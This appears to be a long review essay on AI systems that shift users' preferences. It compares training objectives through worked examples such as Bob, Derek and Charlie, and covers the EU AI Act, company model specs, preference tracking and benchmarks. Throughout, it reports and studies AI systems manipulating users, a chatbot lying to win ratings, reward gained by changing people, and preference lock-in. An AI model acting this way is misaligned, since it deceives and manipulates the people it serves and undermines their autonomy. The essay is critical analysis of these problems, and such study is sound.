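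The commenter's most important point is that good intentions wouldn't solve the problem. A firm that wanted only the best for its users would still have to tell its system which changes are legitimate, and nobody knows how to specify that. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that whether an influence is a side effect depends on what we treat as the optimiser. A recommender may optimise only for the next click while the company that keeps retraining it, or the economy around the company, selects for lasting changes in people. The booking chatbot case raised the same difficulty about intent.

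Her other risk, which gets less attention, draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which expressing a value explicitly, such as in a score, narrows people's attention to what the score measures. Students who watch their grade average may stop noticing whether they are still curious, and so lose the chance to find out that the score left something out. AI could strengthen the effect because it pursues explicit targets so effectively. A person who reads job applications may realize halfway through that she wants a different sort of candidate, but a program given last year's criteria would keep applying them.

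*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model of people who use personal assistants while social norms change. Assistants that represent what their users valued in the past may slow the users' adaptation to new norms. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and the model can't show whether it has happened to anyone.

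Ammann argues that an assistant can wrong someone by failing to change her. Ammann's reason is that we would condemn a society that stopped people from exploring new ways of life, because it would deny them a say in who they become. But not suggesting something is different from stopping people from doing it. An assistant that recommends only the hobbies a man already enjoys leaves him free to take a pottery class. This difference shrinks as he relies on the assistant for more of what he hears about. If he consults it about everything, an omission may have much the same effect as a ban.

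### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers hold an AI system to the standards of its role instead of trying to match it to its user's preferences. A tutor may try to change what a pupil enjoys, but an accountant who did so would be overstepping. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person understand it without taking a view on which option is best. The assistant may also try to talk the person out of something they want to do in anger.

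Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate a chatbot's answers in training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than report what they personally want. So developers already train chatbots to meet standards, even if they describe this as learning preferences.

The proposal would help with Nadia's choice between two careers. Like a good careers adviser, an assistant in this role must inform her and leave the decision to her, so it doesn't have to work out how much weight each of her possible selves deserves.

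But the assistant will still influence her, so the proposal depends on the distinction it was meant to replace. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Ammann, say a good assistant lets a person's values grow through "normatively acceptable" kinds of exploration, reflection and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. We would need the tests that have just run into difficulty to know which kinds are acceptable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise treats how to balance users' short-term wishes and long-term well-being as one of the most important open questions in designing assistants. Alice's request for fast food raises this question.

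The role-based proposal mostly replaces the question of which of Alice's preferences should count with the question of which standards an assistant should follow. The new question is more useful because people can read a published standard, argue about it and check whether a system follows it. Nobody outside a company can easily inspect or dispute a calculation about Alice's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in these standards to negotiate them, which is important because a role can have bad standards. For example, a chatbot that followed the customs of high-pressure selling would harm its customers even though it performed its role well.

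### Where the law and the companies draw the line

Franklin and colleagues discuss the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques used to distort a person's behaviour in a physically or psychologically harmful way. Article 5(1)(a) of the final Act, which has applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, a technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

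The Act's test thus combines hidden means, bypassed reasoning and harm. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone aimed to distort behaviour, because the ban also covers systems that have that effect. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend the ban to systems that learned manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, whether from their training data or by exploiting human feedback, despite the word "purposefully" in the Act, which might seem to require intent. This largely avoids having to decide what a trained system intends.

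Requiring significant harm can allow hidden influence that benefits people. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers this unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The chatbot is still manipulating them by the test of hidden means. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself a harmful manipulative practice.

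The ban concerns decisions, so it is less suited to slow changes in what people want. A court would have to decide whether watching conspiracy videos had significantly harmed Bob, and which decision the recommender had distorted. A case about Alice's assistant would be even harder to prosecute, because the assistant could have soothed her without saying anything false, and the damage to her health might take years to appear.

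AI companies' own rules cover more kinds of influence but aren't legally binding. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Claude may change people's minds by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. These rules would allow the smoking warnings and exclude the crash stories, and they apply even if nobody is harmed. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling her how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out.

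Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. This works for someone who wants code but doesn't want to learn programming. It is less clear what to do about someone who has asked Claude for moral advice every day for two years. She may endorse her reliance because of how it has changed her, as Marta did.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibit a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Hidden means and bypassed reasoning count against the model, and so does something like intent, because the rule refers to an agenda. The rule fits a model that quietly promotes a political party. It is harder to apply to the booking chatbot, which had no cause to promote and had only learned what earned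 good ratings, although the ban on concealing facts would cover its lies.

None of these rules clearly covers the thinking partners that Rahman and colleagues tested, which were told not to take sides but still briefly shifted people's priorities.

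## Can a better training objective remove the incentive?

Even with rules against manipulation, a system trained on real-time reward can still get more reward by changing people. Developers could instead choose an objective that doesn't reward influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives using their dynamic-reward model, in which a person's ratings can change, including through the system's influence. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person does the rating.

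| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it seems right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of her ratings of each step, as she is at that step | She is the one living through it | The system can gain by changing who gives the later ratings |
| Final reward | The sum of her ratings of every step, as she is at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can create a final self who approves |
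| Initial reward | The sum of her ratings of every step, as she was at the start | The system gains nothing from her later approval | It can hold her to old preferences, or change her and leave her unhappy |
| Natural-shifts reward | The sum of the ratings she would probably have given by each step without the system | It lets her develop | It gives no credit for helping her develop further, and can still change her |
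| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her development as it would have been | It rules out influence | It also rules out good influence, often leaving only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her present rating of the next step | The system has no later reward to gain by changing her | It allows clickbait and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | The sum of one chosen version's ratings of every step | If that version is right, the system behaves well | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still change her |
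| ParetoUD | No single sum: every version of her that the system could bring about must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | No version of her loses by her own standards | Often only inaction passes |

Developers already use objectives like some of these. Recommenders trained on clicks come close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is more like final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

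Influence raises total reward in fewer steps under final reward than under real-time reward. If a system shows Bob one conspiracy theory, the converted Bob rates that step at 100, whereas the original Bob rates the step at 10 if the system leaves him alone. Converting him therefore yields more reward after a single step. Under real-time reward, this took three steps because the original Bob rated the conversion step at −100.

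Privileged reward works only if developers know which version of a person, real or idealised, to trust. Companies do something similar when they train a reward model to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, whatever a particular user likes at the time. Sharma and colleagues found that such a model may do little to protect users' own judgment.

Carroll and colleagues prove that developers can turn any objective that scores a whole history into an ordinary, unchanging reward function. To do this, developers include the history in the description of the situation and give the whole score at the end. So standard training methods can in principle handle changing preferences once someone decides how to score the changes.

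### Holding a client to his first preferences

The therapy chatbot trained on Charlie's first preferences shows how initial reward causes preference lock-in. Suppose he believes that his friends secretly dislike him. At first he would rate a reply that agrees with him at 5 and one that questions his belief at −2. Without the chatbot, he would begin to doubt the belief after five sessions, and from then on he would rate agreement at −3 and questioning at 6. Over 20 sessions, the totals are:

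| The chatbot's replies | Rated by Charlie as he was at the start | Rated by Charlie as he would have developed |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 100 | −20 |
| Always question | −40 | 80 |

A chatbot trained on initial reward agrees with him every time. If its agreement also stops him from ever doubting the belief, he will still rate it 5 in the twentieth session, so his ratings won't reveal the problem.

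This chatbot holds Charlie back only by supplying what he used to like, but a system can also gain by preventing change. In the cooking game from the same paper, a player at first enjoys only delivering plates. She is walking past the onions and could easily drop one in a pot on her way back, which would raise the team's score. But handling onions would make her enjoy handling them more, and she would then deliver fewer plates. A robot trained on initial reward therefore has an incentive to block her way.

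Bob's case is worse if he is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins. If he has a small chance of recovering on his own, the best policy under initial reward is to convert him again whenever he recovers, even though he would then object. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him the same, he may state the same preferences again.

### The reluctant poet

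Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone and make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate it at −10 a step.

Suppose the first step only gets Derek started and scores 0. Suppose also that Derek, while he still has the ambition, would rate each later step as a poet at 10 and each step without poetry at 0. Over ten steps, constant encouragement scores 90 by his initial preferences and leaving him alone scores 0, so the assistant encourages him. But the ratings he gives at the time add up to −90, and the total keeps falling for as long as the assistant keeps him writing.

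The assistant's defenders could say that Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance. That may justify some encouragement, and a good friend might urge him to give poetry a year. But after ten years of misery, few friends would still be urging him to pursue an ambition he no longer had.

Clickbait causes the same problem. In the earlier example, a trusting reader rated clickbait at 8 and real news at 5, while a disillusioned reader rated everything at 1. Over ten steps, constant clickbait scores 80 by the trusting reader's ratings, compared with 50 for news. But the reader becomes disillusioned after the first step, so the ratings she gives at each step add up to 17.

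One variant of initial reward avoids the worst of these problems. Before each step, the system plans as if the person's current preferences will never change. It would stop encouraging Derek once he was unhappy, and would have no reason to prefer clickbait once a reader was disillusioned. But it would still make Derek a poet in the first place, and would start encouraging him again if giving up poetry revived his ambition. It would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had already become one.

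### Judging by the person who would have been

Natural-shifts reward deals with lock-in by using the ratings a person would have given without the system, so the system can't raise its score by changing the person's ratings. If Charlie would have begun to doubt his belief after five sessions, the chatbot should question it, because questioning it scores 80 and agreeing scores −20.

But many people see a therapist because they wouldn't have got better on their own. If Charlie would have kept his belief for all 20 sessions without the chatbot's influence, natural-shifts reward gives the same totals as initial reward, and the chatbot goes back to agreeing with him. Natural-shifts reward also fails for Derek. He would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had left him alone, so it scores every step by his ambitious values, and the assistant makes him a poet.

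In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed a related method called path-specific objectives, which Carroll and colleagues group with natural-shifts reward. A news app can get clicks from a crime story in two ways. The reader may click on it because she likes such stories, and it may make her anxious, so that she clicks on more of them later. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect, because developers score the app's choices as if those choices had not influenced the reader's preferences.

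Suppose a calm reader rates crime stories at 2 and other news at 3, while an anxious reader rates crime stories at 6. An app trained on real-time reward can earn a higher score by making readers anxious. Under a path-specific objective, each crime story earns 2 however anxious the reader has become, so the app shows other news.

Now suppose calm readers rate crime stories at 4. The app shows one crime story after another because readers already like them, and the readers still become anxious. Their anxiety doesn't improve the app's score, but the objective doesn't penalize the app for causing it.

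According to Carroll and colleagues, this method assumes that such side effects are generally less harmful than influence the system is directly rewarded for. That seems reasonable for manipulation that takes many coordinated steps, which a system is unlikely to carry out by accident. It is less reasonable when popular content itself changes people. Farquhar and colleagues express this assumption as a condition called stability, but their own simulated recommender did not meet it. Carroll and colleagues add that stability would be hard to check in practice.

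### Penalising the difference

To use either method, developers have to estimate how people would have developed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a way to do this using a platform's records:

1. Collect data on what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences from her history, and test whether those preferences predict her next choice. This requires a formula that links preferences to choices.
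3. Simulate a new recommender. It offers items, the model predicts the person's choice and her next preferences, and the process repeats.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with two baselines: the preferences she started with, and those she would have developed if the recommender had offered items at random.
5. Penalise the recommender for the difference and train it again.

The researchers measure the difference through the items that people choose. For each baseline, they add up

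(her rating of the chosen item) − (the rating she would have given it with the baseline preferences).

Subtracting these penalties with suitable weights gives an objective that, in effect, adds three equally weighted ratings of each chosen item. The first uses the person's current preferences (real-time reward), the second her initial preferences (initial reward), and the third the preferences she would have had after random recommendations (natural-shifts reward).

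The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences changed according to a version of Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by moving people towards those preferences. The table gives the total of a user's ratings over a whole run, averaged across 1,000 simulated runs:

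| Recommender | As users had become | As they were at the start | As they would have been after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users into a narrow range of preferences. The users ended up liking what it offered, but under their original preferences their ratings would have totaled slightly less than zero. The penalty kept their preferences much closer to both baselines.

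Engagement fell by 30% for the long-horizon recommender, to below that of the short-horizon recommender without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree. The improvement in the other two columns is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to raise those numbers.

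These figures come from training and testing directly on the simulated users. A real company couldn't safely test a manipulative recommender on its customers, so it would have to train on a model learned from past data. When the researchers trained this way, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%, and the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one.

But the model overestimated how users would rate the unpenalised recommender's choices if their preferences had developed from random items. It estimated a total of 1.48, when the true total was −1.83. It correctly estimated that the rating would be negative under users' initial preferences. So a developer who checked this recommender against both baselines would have seen conflicting results, with the first falsely reassuring.

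The formula has a further weakness. If a system leaves people liking what they get less than they otherwise would have, the difference is negative, and the penalty becomes a bonus. With the three parts weighted equally, the examples give these totals over ten steps:

| Example | Influence | No influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | 800 − 1,000 − 1,000 = −1,200 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
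| Derek and poetry | −90 + 90 + 90 = 90 | 0 |
| Constant clickbait, compared with constant news | 17 + 80 + 80 = 177 | 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 |

The penalty protects Bob because the system would have made him easier to please, but it doesn't protect Derek or the disillusioned reader, whom the system would make harder to please. Penalising changes in either direction might help, and the researchers say that other measures could easily replace theirs.

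The researchers had to test the method in simulation because nobody can observe real users' preferences to check the estimates. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, so learning how preferences change could require much more varied data. The method also needs a formula for how people choose, though the model still estimated preferences fairly well in one test where the researchers used a somewhat wrong formula. But the paper uses "preferences" to mean whatever explains a person's next choice, so even a perfect estimate could miss a slow change in that person's values.

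### Giving every self a veto

Constrained real-time reward avoids these failures by prohibiting all influence. But Charlie's chatbot would then have to let his beliefs and preferences develop exactly as they would have without it, so it could keep him company but not treat him.

ParetoUD allows influence if every version of the person would welcome the result. A policy passes if, for each version θ that the system could bring about,

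expected total rating by θ with the system ≥ expected total rating by θ with inaction.

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided would be worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

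The rule never adds one version's ratings to another's, so it doesn't need to put them on the same scale. But it often leaves the choice open. Suppose Nadia will stay undecided if her assistant says nothing, and every version of her rates indecision at 0. Both careers pass, and neither is better for every version. If she would instead choose career A by herself, the rule forbids the assistant from persuading her to choose B, even though both her later selves would prefer B, because today she rates A at 10 and B at 4.

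The optimal policies Carroll and colleagues derive show how cautious the rule is. The table covers the case where Bob and the reader start in their original states and privileged reward favours the person's original self.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Show news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | Show news |
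| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| Privileged | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news |

Under final reward, the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, presumably because his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of all the poetry.

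Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a bad result in all three cases. They do so by choosing inaction every time, which here includes showing ordinary news. They would also leave Diana on her sofa, because her ratings are identical to Bob's.

ParetoUD may become stricter as systems become more capable, because a more capable system could create more versions of a person, and each version has a veto even if the system would never create it. If a maths tutor could turn a pupil into someone who hated maths, the lessons would be acceptable only if that hypothetical pupil preferred them to no lessons.

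Kanwal and Tran likewise expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in most real situations. Inaction always passes because the rule compares it with itself. Kanwal and Tran instead argue that it passes because it leaves the person's reward function unchanged, but people also change on their own. Even though inaction passes, the system must choose a better policy if one also passes. Their prediction is still plausible, because a person's possible selves will often disagree. Carroll and colleagues make the same criticism of their own rule, and suggest that developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all if only inaction passes.

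The rule can also approve influence that looks harmful. In another of the paper's examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. A system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks the two he originally wanted. His rating of his own situation then falls from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and still short of his new target.

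ParetoUD nevertheless recommends making him anxious, apparently because each version of him, considered separately, prefers drinking two units to drinking one. The rule can't count the added worry as a loss, because that would mean comparing the calm man's rating with the anxious man's. Carroll and colleagues call this result hard to assess.

### Limiting the size and speed of influence

In a workshop paper published in February 2026, Kanwal and Tran propose to allow some influence but limit it. At each time t, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a chosen baseline. If we call this distance gap(t), the limits are

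gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ at every step.

B is a budget for total influence up to time T, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences can shift. The system looks for the policy that most improves the person's estimated well-being within these limits. Unlike ParetoUD, this approach could allow a chatbot to help Charlie question his belief a little at a time, even if some version of him would object.

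As written, though, the second limit restricts how far a person can be from the baseline but not how quickly she can get there. If δ is 5, a system may move her by 5 in a single step and keep her there. To limit speed, developers would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

The budget also penalises lasting change heavily. If B is 50, keeping a pupil's liking for maths 1 unit above the baseline uses up the budget in 50 steps. If the measured period is longer than that, the tutor would have to bring her back to the baseline. A shift of 5 units that lasted five steps would use only half the budget, though it might do more harm.

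Averages can also miss influence. Suppose a recommender is equally likely to move a centrist user to the far left or the far right. Her expected position stays in the centre, so the gap is zero even though she is certain to end up at an extreme. This would count as influence under the definition Carroll and colleagues use, because that definition compares the probability of each possible outcome.

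Kanwal and Tran add four other conditions:

- A person's immediate wants, goals and deeper values should not conflict too much. The assistant that soothed Alice might pass, because it removed the conflict between her appetite and her worries.
- She should not regret the outcome when she looks back. This has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob has no regrets.
- The system should not increase the factual errors that affect her preferences.
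- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The condition on factual errors is the most promising, because it uses information that the ratings leave out. It could distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from Diana's exercise, because only the conspiracy theories create false beliefs. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an error, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited.

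They describe their paper as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. They ran no experiments, so it is unclear whether a system could meet all the conditions at once and still be useful.

### What would have happened without the system?

Natural-shifts reward, the constrained objective, ParetoUD and the proposed limits all compare the system with a baseline. The obvious baseline is how the person would have developed without the system. But she will usually use other systems too, and their effects may overlap.

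Suppose two news apps can both make a reader anxious about crime. We measure her anxiety from 0 to 10:

| Apps she uses | Her anxiety |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the first | 8 |
| Only the second | 8 |
| Both | 10 |

If we remove the first app and leave the second, her anxiety falls from 10 to 8, so the first app's influence is 2. The second app's influence is also 2. Both would stay within a limit of 3, although together they raised her anxiety from 0 to 10. If neither app had any effect alone and using both still produced 10, we would blame each for the whole 10.

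Removing both apps gives a baseline of 0, but it makes each developer responsible for the other's product. We would also have to decide whether to remove other influences, such as television, advertising or her brother's constant talk about burglaries.

Other systems can reverse which action an objective favours. Suppose a rival site would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist after the first step and keep him one. Under natural-shifts reward, the original Bob rates only the first step, and the conspiracy theorist rates the other nine. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 900 = 800, while leaving him alone scores 10 − 900 = −890. The objective that protected Bob now favours showing him conspiracy theories, because the rival site would have converted him anyway.

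The constrained objective would forbid the system from protecting Bob, since he would then develop differently than he otherwise would have. ParetoUD does better because the original Bob can still veto the conspiracy theories. But Bob the conspiracy theorist also has a veto, and he could use it to block attempts to persuade him out of his beliefs.

Using a person's initial preferences as the baseline avoids guessing how they would have changed without the system. But every later change then counts against the system, including changes caused by school, friends and other apps. And if another app had already made the person anxious, the baseline would include that anxiety.

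Carroll and colleagues chose random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender. They say the ideal baseline is how someone would develop if she could see and take in everything available and choose freely. A random feed removes the recommender's own selection, but it still depends on what people have posted, and many people write posts to suit the algorithms of large platforms. Random content isn't neutral either. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite evidence that users closely follow even random recommendations.

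Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to use X with or without its algorithm, so they measured the effect of one system while the others kept running. To learn how two apps interact, researchers could randomly assign people to use the first, the second, both or neither. This would fill in all four rows of the anxiety table, but it wouldn't settle how much of the combined effect each developer should be held responsible for. Longer experiments would also be difficult, because people who lost one app could switch to another or keep hearing about the lost app's content from friends.

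Even a perfect estimate of how a person would have turned out without the system might not be a good standard. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a system's effects with those of no intervention isn't enough when a person is already heading for harm, for example through addiction. They suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. Developers could use that standard however many other apps a pupil has, because it depends only on how a good tutor would influence her. But they would first have to decide which kinds of influence make a tutor good, and the baseline was meant to avoid that judgement.

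## How can a system keep up with values that are changing?

A system could respect every limit on influence and still serve Alice badly, because it also has to notice when she changes. Suppose her assistant keeps an estimate of how much she wants healthy food, from 0 to 10. Each meal she chooses gives it a new observation, and it revises the estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate).

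The difference in brackets is the surprise, and K is the fraction of it that the assistant adds to its estimate. If K is 0, the assistant never learns, and if K is 1, it relies entirely on her latest meal.

Now suppose her real rating drops from 8 to 3 and stays there. If her choices reflected it exactly, the estimates would be:

| Meals since the change | K = 0.2 | K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
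| 1 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

After n observations, (1 − K)ⁿ of the gap remains. Five observations therefore close 67% of it at K = 0.2 and 97% at K = 0.5.

The higher setting looks better only because the table leaves out noise. Alice's choices also vary from day to day without any lasting change in her preferences, and the estimate picks up K/(2 − K) of that variance, which is 11% at K = 0.2 and 33% at K = 0.5. If the rating implied by a single meal is typically 2 points away from her real rating, the estimate will typically be off by 0.7 points at K = 0.2 and 1.2 at K = 0.5, even when she hasn't changed at all. A developer has to balance how quickly the assistant responds to real changes against how much it responds to noise.

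The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft, finds the best compromise if her real rating moves in random steps. If those steps have variance q and the noise has variance r, the best K satisfies

K²/(1 − K) = q/r.

So K = 0.2 suits someone whose real steps have 5% of the variance of the noise, and K = 0.5 suits someone whose real steps have 50%. The formula doesn't supply q and r, though, and the kidney study showed how hard they are to separate.

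An assistant that assumes preferences are fixed and averages everything it has seen gives each new observation a smaller weight, K, than the last. If it has seen 100 meals from before the person's tastes changed, five new ones move its estimate only about 5% of the way to the new tastes.

Some departures from a person's usual behaviour are temporary compromises, rather than noise or a change in values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe an employee who values honesty but whose manager tells her to withhold some information from a client during a negotiation. They argue that people often compromise like this for a while and then return to their values. An assistant with a high K would record that she cares less about honesty and might start drafting evasive emails for her. Knowing about the manager's instruction would help the assistant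 more than any choice of K.

### Discounting old data

Developers can apply the same idea when they train a chatbot on human feedback. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation to do this. It multiplies the weight of each comparison between answers by γ for every time step since someone made the comparison. Setting γ to 0.95 is roughly the same as setting K to 0.05, and a comparison then loses half its weight about every 14 steps.

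Their analysis splits the error into a learning part, which comes from limited data, and a tracking part, which comes from changes in preferences. Discounting older data more steeply reduces the tracking error but leaves less data to learn from.

To test the method, the researchers created data in which they knew when preferences had changed. In one experiment, they labelled the early comparisons with one reward model and the later ones with another, switching after 50, 65 or 80 of 100 time steps. They also varied how many labels the switch reversed. In another, they used survey answers that shifted gradually from American ones towards German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from Meta, and counted how often it favoured the answer preferred at the end.

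When the change was recent and reversed most judgments, discounting beat the standard methods by up to about 20 percentage points. In the survey experiment it scored above 60%, versus around 55% for the standard methods. When nothing changed, it did as well as the ordinary method. Just telling the chatbot the date of each comparison made little difference.

These are good results on a fairly easy version of the problem. Preferences moved once, in one direction, and in some experiments the researchers set γ using the date of the change, which a real developer wouldn't know. The finished chatbot also stops learning, so, as Son and colleagues acknowledge, future users will get a model that reflects past preferences.

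Discounting by age can also neglect preferences that a person may still hold. Suppose Alice mentions once that she never wants to eat meat from a particular farm. Two years later, the system gives that remark almost no weight, although she has never withdrawn it. A remark's age alone is poor evidence that someone has changed her mind, especially about things that seldom come up.

### Tests with users who change

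Until recently, tests of personal assistants mostly checked whether they remembered what a user had said, and some still do. *Towards Natural Personalization*, a benchmark from March 2026, leaves changing preferences to future work, but several other benchmarks from that year include them.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can tell what a user prefers now, given a long history in which life events make the user's earlier statements outdated. It varies how explicitly users express their preferences, to separate failures to find an old statement from failures to revise a belief about the user. It concludes that current models and memory methods cannot work out what someone wants now, which is a different skill from remembering what they said. If Alice said in January that she runs every morning and in May that she had broken her ankle, an assistant could recall both facts and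 still suggest a running route in June.

The user histories in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) cover more than ten years, and about 20% of the recorded behaviour doesn't reflect the user's real preferences. A rough calculation shows how many surprising choices an assistant should wait for before concluding that a user has changed. Suppose that one choice in a hundred marks the start of a real change, and that 80% of choices fit the new taste after a change, compared with 20% that fit it by accident when there has been no change. After one choice that fits the new taste, the probability that the user has just changed rises from 1% to about 4%. After two in a row it is 14%, after three 39%, and after four 72%. An assistant could therefore keep K low most of the time and raise it, or ask a question, after three or four surprises in the same direction.

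*UserToolBench* (2026) hides the user's profile, so the assistant has to infer it from past behaviour before choosing software tools. Its designers say assistants should stay uncertain when the evidence conflicts. Their test of changing preferences is preliminary, and they warn that artificial dialogues may lack the hesitation and wandering of real ones.

The test closest to daily use is *Why Bother Me Again?* (October 2026). It treats preferences about how an assistant should behave as dependent on the person, the context and the time. Part of the history comes from live sessions, where the assistant learns from the consequences of its own behaviour instead of reading a prepared record. But the researchers fix the changes in preferences in advance, so the test can show that an assistant missed a change but not that it caused one.

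### One estimate for each person

Most chatbots learn one set of preferences from many people, which can completely hide changes in what individuals want. Suppose 60 of 100 users want direct answers and 40 want more caveats. If 20 people then switch in each direction, the totals are still 60 and 40, so training on those totals gives no reason to change the chatbot, even though 40 people now want something different.

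This supports the argument for learning each person's preferences separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites results in which personalised models did 15 to 30% better than others on LaMP, a set of personalisation tasks. It recommends that systems adapt at different speeds, using the immediate context for each reply, the session for temporary goals, and long-term learning for stable traits. Alice's assistant could then treat "something quick tonight" as a preference for that evening only.

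A personal estimate rests on far less data than an average over millions of people, so noise affects it more. The paper also accepts that personalisation can lead to filter bubbles, value lock-in and manipulation, but considers these risks manageable if every user's version keeps the same safety limits. Such limits can stop an assistant from helping one user hurt another, but they may not stop it from narrowing Alice's diet to five dishes, since each suggestion would be safe.

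### Whose change is the system tracking?

So far the system has only observed a person's values. If it also influences them, it can make its estimate accurate either by correcting the estimate or by changing the person's values to match it.

Suppose Alice's real liking for burgers is 2, but her assistant estimates it at 6 and makes suggestions to match. Each week the estimate moves 20% of the way towards her real taste. Because she eats what it suggests, her taste also moves 5% of the way towards the estimate. They eventually meet at

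(0.05 × 6 + 0.20 × 2) / (0.05 + 0.20) = 2.8.

From then on the assistant predicts Alice perfectly. But a fifth of the original error disappeared because she changed, and a developer who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would miss this. If the estimate moved 50% of the way each week, Alice and the estimate would meet at about 2.4, so faster learning reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

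Alice's behaviour may not reveal the cause even to someone looking for it. Suppose the share of burgers among her orders rises by 2 percentage points a week while the assistant suggests burgers four times a week. If d is her own weekly drift and e is the effect of each suggestion, then

d + 4e = 2.

Perhaps d is 2 and the suggestions have no effect, or d is 0 and each suggestion adds half a point. More weeks of data won't distinguish between these possibilities as long as the number of suggestions stays at four.

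Pausing the suggestions gives the missing equation. If the assistant makes no burger suggestions for a few weeks and the share still rises by 1.2 points a week, then d is 1.2 and e is 0.2, so the suggestions caused 0.8 of the 2 points. This works only if the suggestions have no influence after they stop. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who had started following activists because of the algorithm would have kept seeing their posts after switching it off. A pause can therefore miss lasting influence, and measuring that would require some people to go without the system from the start.

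If the assistant suggests burgers when it detects that Alice is already leaning towards them, suggestions and burgers will rise together even if the suggestions have no effect. Choosing the weeks with suggestions at random avoids this problem, but one person provides very little data. If chance alone typically moves her weekly change by 5 points and the suggestions add 1, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 400 weeks with suggestions and 400 without, or about 15 years in all. A company could combine data from thousands of users and get an answer in weeks, but that answer would be an average, and Alice may be much easier or harder to influence than most people.

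Asking her is quicker. If she says that her doctor has told her to gain weight, the assistant learns that she has changed and that it probably didn't cause the change. If she repeats something the assistant told her in March, it should be more cautious. Reasons can mislead, because people don't always know why they changed. Someone like Marta, whose companion app turned her against her friends, will sincerely give reasons that came from the app.

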